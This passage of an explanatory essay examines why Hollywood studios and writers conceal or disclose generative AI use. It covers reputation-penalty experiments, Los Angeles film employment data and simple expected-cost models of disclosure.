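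ProMarket (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which telling listeners that a song was AI-generated also didn't lower their opinion of it, whether or not it had vocals. But the songs were all electronic dance music, whose fans are used to music made with machines.

People seem to judge creators who use AI more harshly than the work they make with it. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* summarises research in which evaluators rated work by a human and an AI no lower than work by two humans. But they thought the creator who had used AI had made less effort, and so was less competent and trustworthy.

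*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which everyone heard the same short piece of music. Some believed it was by the Oscar-winning composer Hans Zimmer, and others believed it was by a first-year music student. Mentioning a collaboration with AI damaged both reputations. Zimmer's only advantage was that listeners assumed he had relied on the AI less. A famous director who is open about AI may therefore lose as much respect as anyone else, but be better able to withstand the loss.

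If these results carry over to Hollywood, disclosure should hurt a writer more than a studio. People may rate the studio's film only slightly lower, but a writer relies on reputation to get the next job.

### What people pay to watch

Box-office figures are a better test of dislike than ratings, but few films besides *Young Washington* have made their AI use well known before release. D'Silva (2026) reports in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* that its director, Jon Erwin, defended the technology as a way to keep the production "safe" and "affordable". The film still took twice its production budget, so openness about AI doesn't necessarily ruin a film's box office. Nobody can say whether it would have taken more if Erwin had kept quiet.

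Disclosure went less well for *Ice Cream Man*. Eli Roth confirmed that the film contained generative AI and said "I misspoke" (Welch, 2026), which suggests that he had earlier said something different. Social media users attacked him for the admission, but it isn't clear how much of their anger was about the AI and how much was about the earlier statement. Rampe was already in the cinema when he noticed the scene he disliked so much.

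The fully AI-generated *Gods Don't Give Gifts* should be a stronger test, but it opened only in December 2026. Netflix's 300 titles aren't a good test either, because viewers didn't know which titles they were, and a subscriber who dislikes the AI in one series pays the same monthly fee unless they cancel.

Music provides more data on behaviour. AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in spring 2026 but less than 3% of streams, and bots probably accounted for most of those streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The low share is weak evidence that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer keeps the tracks it identifies as AI out of its recommendations, and most new songs by unknown musicians presumably get few streams anyway.

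Advertising research gives conflicting answers. Mobilo's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University. Their AI-generated advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than advertisements by human experts, but clicks fell by 31.5% once people learned that AI had made the advertisements. If both figures apply to the same advertisements, a labelled AI advertisement would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human one (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.82). TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports a study of 900 Americans in which four kinds of label caused no decline on any measure. Clicks may be more sensitive to a label because people lose nothing by ignoring an advertisement, while someone who has waited two years for a sequel has a stronger reason to overlook the label.

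### How colleagues judge AI users

Outside the film business, researchers have repeatedly found that people think less of co-workers who use AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), participants rated employees who used generative AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who used other tools or got other help. PsyPost reports, however, that the penalty disappeared for a digital task that obviously suited AI, and that people who often used AI themselves were less likely to call other users lazy.

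Programmers offer the best evidence on whether familiarity with AI removes the stigma of using it, because researchers have run similar experiments in two very different workplaces. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author 9% less competent on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The engineers worked at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted AI, according to Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. Almost all of the penalty came from non-adopters, who marked the author down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for adopters.

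Butler and colleagues then tested 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code labeled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed, but a junior title lowered the ratings of identical code. Some engineers may have overlooked the AI label because it was in a short note beside the code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Still, the result agrees with the one from China.

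Screenwriters seem more like the Chinese engineers than the Microsoft ones, since only about two in five of the Indian and Nordic screenwriters in the earlier surveys said they used AI. If writers in Los Angeles are similar, a writer who admits using a chatbot will often be talking to someone who doesn't use one or says they don't.

People may even pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had one group count emojis for a bonus, in some cases with AI help. They then gave 491 other people a small sum, and each could spend part of it to destroy a counter's bonus. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of counters who had relied on AI for every task. Some people in such games destroy strangers' money for no clear reason, so the AI use probably didn't cause all of the destruction. Counting emojis is also an odd stand-in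 for writing a film, because AI did the entire job for these counters.

One of their findings is awkward for honest writers. People punished counters who only said they hadn't used AI more harshly than counters whose records confirmed they hadn't. Where AI is available and disapproved of, denying its use makes some people suspicious.

People who use AI may still penalize others for using it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers did a task with AI recommendations and later scored other workers. They took off more points for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting an answer wrong. If Hollywood is similar, a writer can sincerely look down on AI users, use AI alone at home and expect the same contempt from everyone else. That expectation would be enough to keep writers quiet about their AI use without anyone enforcing it.

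The 2026 study *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* suggests that freelancers have a particular reason to hide AI use because clients' reviews decide whether they get more work. Writers, editors and effects artists in Hollywood also move from project to project, and most depend on word of mouth.

### Fewer jobs to go round

Film and television workers in Los Angeles have much less work than they used to. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that the county's industry averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in 2025, about 52,700 (36.3%) fewer than at its 2022 peak. LAist reported that FilmLA, the local filming office, counted 19,694 days of filming on location in 2025, 16.1% fewer than in 2024. The third quarter of 2026 had 4,171 days, nearly 29% below the five-year average, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026).

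AI seems to explain little of this so far. Production of cinema films in the county fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county's analysts attributed more than three-quarters of the fall to losing market share to other places. On that estimate, all other causes combined, including AI, account for less than 13 percentage points. Los Angeles's share of American streaming series also fell, from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. At its 2019 share, it would have made about 143 of the 414 series produced in 2025 instead of 98.

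Otis College's *Report on the Creative Economy* concluded in 2026 that AI was not responsible for recent job losses in California's creative economy, and attributed them to structural changes in film, television and traditional media. The timing supports this, since jobs peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and writers and actors went on strike in 2023.

These totals don't separate VFX workers from everyone else, so they could hide heavy losses from AI in that trade. AI tools now do rotoscoping, for instance. According to No Film School, Janice Min connected AI with the artists who were weeks from losing their homes. But studios had been sending effects work to cheaper countries for years, and losing jobs to Vancouver or Mumbai could also have put Los Angeles artists in that position.

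People can resent AI without knowing how many jobs it has taken. IATSE, the union for film crews, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as it doesn't take their jobs, according to Duke University. Someone who praises an AI tool to colleagues who have been out of work for a year can expect a cold response, even if most of their jobs moved elsewhere.

### When silence pays

A studio or creative suffers some harm, D, from disclosing AI use, and some harm, L, if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected harm from staying silent is p × L, so they are better off silent when p × L is less than D. With invented values of 10 for D and 40 for L, that is true as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%.

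The harm from disclosing AI use depends partly on timing. PetaPixel wrote that it would be "madness" for a 2026 Oscar nominee to admit using AI after what had happened to *The Brutalist*. The same admission a month after the ceremony would probably do far less harm.

The chance of exposure depends on how many people know. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the AI in public. Once 288 people know, the chance that at least one does so reaches 25% (1 − 0.999^288). A big film could easily have that many, although confidentiality terms make each of them less likely to talk. A screenwriter who uses a chatbot alone runs almost no risk of exposure, which may be why writers have been slower than directors to talk about using AI.

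Job losses increase both costs, but they don't necessarily make silence more attractive. If a shortage of work doubles D to 20 and L to 80, the break-even point is still 25%. The shortage probably has more effect on whether people use AI at all, because it pushes them to work faster or more cheaply than their rivals.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra's *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a more elaborate model of this choice for people who post on platforms such as YouTube. Viewers in the model value work less if it has an AI label, and even less if the platform catches the creator hiding the AI. Under some conditions, creators disclose AI use if their viewers hardly mind it, avoid AI if their viewers hate it, and use it secretly if their viewers fall in between.

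An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI saves a creator 5, the chance of exposure is 10%, and L is D plus 30, where the 30 comes from people's anger at the secrecy. A creator who discloses loses D, and one who stays silent has an expected loss of 0.1 × (D + 30). If D is below about 3.3, the creator does best by disclosing. If D is between 3.3 and 20, the creator does best by using AI secretly, because the expected loss is smaller than both D and the 5 that AI saves. If D is above 20, the expected loss from even secret use is more than 5, so the creator does better without AI.

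Hollywood loosely fits this pattern. Directors who use AI for backgrounds and storyboards can be open about it, while Guillermo del Toro says he wants nothing to do with generative AI. Many writers may be in between.

When well-known people admit using AI, the next admission becomes less newsworthy, which lowers D for everyone else. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of AI in the workplace, makes the related point that knowing who uses AI tells colleagues less as the tools become standard. The tools were already standard among the Microsoft engineers, who rated their comfort with disclosing AI-written code at 6.17 out of 7. But whether a lower D ends the secrecy depends on what happens to L.

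| Situation | D | L | Silence is cheaper while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike both AI and secrecy | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| People mind AI less but still resent secrecy | 2 | 32 | About 6% |
| People mind AI less and hardly care about secrecy | 2 | 8 | 25% |

If people still resent secrecy, most productions with a large crew should start disclosing their AI use. If people stop caring about secrecy too, disclosure may never become common, because productions have so little to gain from it. Few novelists tell readers they used a spellchecker, and nobody accuses them of lying. For routine jobs such as dialogue cleanup, indifference to secrecy seems more likely than resentment. Resentment will probably last longer for scripts and performances, where people care most about who did the work.

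### Reasons to claim more AI, or none

Executives also have to consider investors, who may reward a company for using AI. If disclosing its AI use would add 15 to a company's value through investors' reactions and subtract 10 through viewers' reactions, the company would gain by disclosing it, even if no one would otherwise find out. It would also gain by exaggerating its AI use, at least until investors found out.

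A company can get most of the 15 without incurring the 10 by giving investors a total and leaving out the titles. Netflix did roughly this, whatever its reasons, when it counted 300 titles and named three. Viewers who object to AI then don't know which series to avoid. A company could therefore overstate its AI use to shareholders while understating it to each film's audience, though Min mentioned only the understatement.

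Some film-makers want viewers to know as well. For Erwin, publicity about the AI in *Young Washington* is also advertising for his business.

Productions that advertise having used no AI, as *Heretic* and *Pluribus* did in their credits, seem to expect the statement to help them. The evidence that it does is weak. In a second experiment by Carnevale and two colleagues, people assessed an employee at an advertising agency. Admitting to AI use hurt the employee's reputation, but saying that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences, without AI, didn't improve it compared with saying nothing. Todasco's readers also didn't rate a story labeled as human-written any higher on average. A false "no AI" credit would be worse than silence if someone exposed it, because it is plainly a lie.

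Makers of such films may care more about the principle, or about the goodwill of writers and crews, than about ticket sales. They could still change the incentives for everyone else. If most films made without generative AI said so in their credits, viewers would assume that the remaining films had used it, and keeping quiet would no longer protect anyone. But this would work only if viewers believed the credits.
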